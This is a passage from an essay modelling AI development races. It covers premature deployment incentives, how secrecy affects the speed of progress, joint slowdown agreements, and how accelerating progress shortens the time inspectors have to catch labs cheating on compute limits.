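If I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 500, a player prefers to deploy first once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper limit to 262.5 but doesn't change the lower one, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making any player deploy later.

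Deployment can come even earlier if players trust themselves more than their rivals. With the same numbers, a player deploys once V exceeds about 6 if it thinks its own system is one percentage point more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it thinks the difference is two points, it deploys at any positive V. Believing that a catastrophe would be terrible gives such a player a reason to deploy sooner, because it thinks its rival's system is more likely to cause one.

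Tan suggests making the player that deploys liable for the harm, or giving the follower part of the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize for the suicide region to disappear. Such a large share may be hard to enforce against a winner as dominant as Tan assumes.

The cancellation holds only if the rival deploys with the same risk when a player waits, as Tan assumes. If the rival would also wait, the catastrophe no longer appears on both sides of the comparison, so a larger catastrophe does deter deployment. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's view, their model applies before a race begins, while the cancellation applies once each player expects the other to accelerate. The disagreement is therefore about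 whether players can still change each other's expectations.

In Tan's model, the value of AGI grows at an average rate that neither player influences. The chance that a system is safe rises with time, following 1 − e^(−safety rate × years). If the safety rate is 0.5, that chance reaches 78 per cent after three years. If feedback brings deployment forward to 18 months, it is only 53 per cent.

Without spillovers, the leader's lead in calendar time stays the same even if feedback widens the gap between the players, so a leader that is far ahead may still have reason to deploy in a hurry. After three years of safety research at this rate, waiting another 34 days raises the chance of safety by about one percentage point, which is the most that a leader with 3.5 times its rival's efficiency can gain before the rival reaches the same level.

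*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument using a simple model by Joe Carlsmith. A developer is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that its safety methods can handle. Tests that warn it before it leaves that range are useful only if it can then stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Acceleration also gives the developer less time at each level of capability to extend the safe range before reaching the next one.

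### Whether rivalry speeds up progress

More competitors usually means more research in total, but the growth rate also depends on how much they share. Suppose three equal labs, each with an effort of 1, share all their methods and λ is 0.5. Progress runs at √3, or 1.73 times the speed of one such lab working alone. If a race then makes each lab raise its effort by half but stop sharing, each progresses at √1.5, or 1.22 times that same baseline. Progress is 29 per cent slower than before the race, even though research spending has risen by 50 per cent.

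The slowdown comes from duplication, because three labs that keep their results secret each have to make the same discoveries. To advance as fast as a combined lab, each would have to do as much research as the three now do in total. Real labs are somewhere between full secrecy and full sharing, because researchers change jobs and rivals can study released products.

Secrecy can also determine whether progress accelerates. Burtsev extends the reproduction number described earlier to several labs that learn from one another. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement at either of two labs leads to a further 0.7 per cent there and 0.4 per cent at its rival in the next cycle. Neither lab could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below the threshold of one. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent in the next cycle, so together they exceed the threshold. If secrecy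 cuts the transfer from 0.4 to 0.2, the sum falls to 0.9 and the gains shrink with each cycle.

If one lab is 1 per cent ahead, the same numbers give a difference in the next cycle's gains of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per cent. Sharing therefore speeds up the field but reduces the leader's advantage, so a leader may refuse to share even when refusing slows its own progress.

In Aghion and colleagues' step-by-step model, the gap between an industry's two firms also affects how much research each does. When the firms are level, both try to advance the frontier. When one is ahead, only the leader can advance it, while the other tries to catch up. If each step is very large, a leader one step ahead earns almost all the available profit, so it stops doing research. The frontier then stands still until the follower catches up.

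Easier imitation therefore has two opposite effects, bringing the firms level more often but making it less rewarding to get ahead. The next table gives solutions to the model's equations for large steps, using a 5 per cent interest rate and invented profits that make taking the lead five times as valuable as catching up.

| Rate at which followers catch up by imitation, per year | Research rate of each firm when level | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier steps per year |
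|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 19% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 58% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 82% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.19 |

Some imitation raises growth by 28 per cent here, but a lot nearly halves it. If steps are very small, a leader does about as much research as a firm that is level with its rival, so a wide gap matters less. Growth is still faster when firms are level, because both are then working at the frontier. Aghion and colleagues also find that stronger competition between products usually raises growth, because firms do more research to get ahead of a level rival.

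The firms' choices set the growth rate in this model, but growth doesn't accelerate. Each step improves technology by the same proportion and is as hard as the last. If better technology made the next step cheaper, the leader would have an advantage, and the firms might rarely be level. The leader could still do less research once further efficiency added little to its profit. A modeller would have to compare how fast research gets cheaper with how fast the reward for being further ahead declines.

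AI developers can still win new kinds of work from people after overtaking every rival, so the reward may not decline for a long time. A dominant developer therefore may not slow down.

### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to slow down changes a growth rate that the developers produce together. Suppose four equal labs share a pool of methods and λ is 0.5. If one lab halves its research, total effort falls by an eighth and progress slows by about 6 per cent. If all four halve their research, progress slows by 29 per cent. A lab that acts alone makes the same cut but gets less than a quarter of the slowdown, so it has much more reason to slow down as part of a group.

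When AI does all the research and λ is 1, halving every lab's chips doubles the time needed to reach any later level of efficiency, for any value of p. The leader's lead in time also doubles, from five weeks to ten in the earlier example. A joint slowdown therefore gives the leader more time for safety work, whereas a larger lead in efficiency did not.

Such a limit only delays acceleration. In Burtsev's model, adding or removing computing power or researchers changes the speed of progress but not the reproduction number. To bring that number below one, an agreement would have to restrict how much AI contributes to research, what share of improvements reaches the next generation or how much labs learn from one another. Restricting what labs share could also hold back safety if it stopped them from exchanging safety methods.

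The design of a limit affects who will accept it. Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips for research and the follower has 50,000. If both halve their use, the leader still has twice as many as the follower, and the follower keeps falling behind. If both accept a limit of 50,000, the follower gives up nothing. The leader will prefer the proportional cut and the follower will prefer the common limit, even if both want slower progress.

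Proposals for joint pacing became prominent in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to pace frontier development, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model offers one reason a developer might ask for common rules while investing heavily in speed. As UChicago Harris reports, such rules reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals. A firm can therefore support them out of self-interest, and its continued investment doesn't prove it is insincere.

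In the same model, one firm can also slow the others by committing to more safety and less speed, because they then have less to fear from it. A cautious public project has a similar benefit. But a commitment works only if rivals believe it, and a firm with a large lead in an accelerating race could break its promise and be too far ahead to catch before they responded.

Agreements between countries face further obstacles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and that the race could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

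### Cheating and verification

Whether an agreement lasts depends on what a participant can gain by breaking it. Suppose two identical labs agree on a limit, and one secretly uses 10 per cent more chips for research than the limit allows. The table gives the cheating lab's efficiency divided by the honest lab's, again with λ = 1.

| Time before discovery | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
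| 1 year | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 years | 1.09 | 1.16 | 2.04 |
| 1.8 years | 1.10 | 1.20 | 100 |

A small violation brings a small advantage that never becomes decisive when progress slows over time, but if progress accelerates, the same violation looks almost harmless for the first year and then decides the race. The last figure is unrealistic because it comes from just before the equations' solution becomes infinite, but a cheating lab needs far less than a hundredfold advantage to win.

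In calendar time, the cheating lab gains 10 per cent of the time it goes undetected. Suppose the honest lab can tolerate an efficiency advantage of at most 10 per cent. If efficiency doubles every eight months, that advantage equals about 33 days of progress, so inspectors have about 11 months to discover the violation. If efficiency doubled every month, they would have about six weeks. An inspection system that works well today could therefore become too slow as progress speeds up, even if it operates the same way and labs cheat no more than before.

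The usual way to deter cheating is to threaten to abandon the agreement once someone breaks it. This threat also weakens as progress accelerates, because a lab that cheats has little mutual restraint left to lose if the race will end within months of the cheater being caught. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain if it is made before acceleration begins, although developers then have less evidence that they need one.

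Tan argues that verifying AGI research slows a race during development but makes its last stage less stable, when a player may try to break out and deploy first. Giving the follower a share of the prize would reduce that temptation. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that, in a highly decisive race, inspections could also lead two labs to cut safety by revealing that they are almost level.

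Inspectors could avoid much of this second problem by reporting only whether each lab has kept to its limit, without revealing how capable its systems are. They would still have to check how labs use their chips as well as how many they have, because a lab could stay within a limit on total computing power and still speed up its progress by moving chips from serving customers to research.
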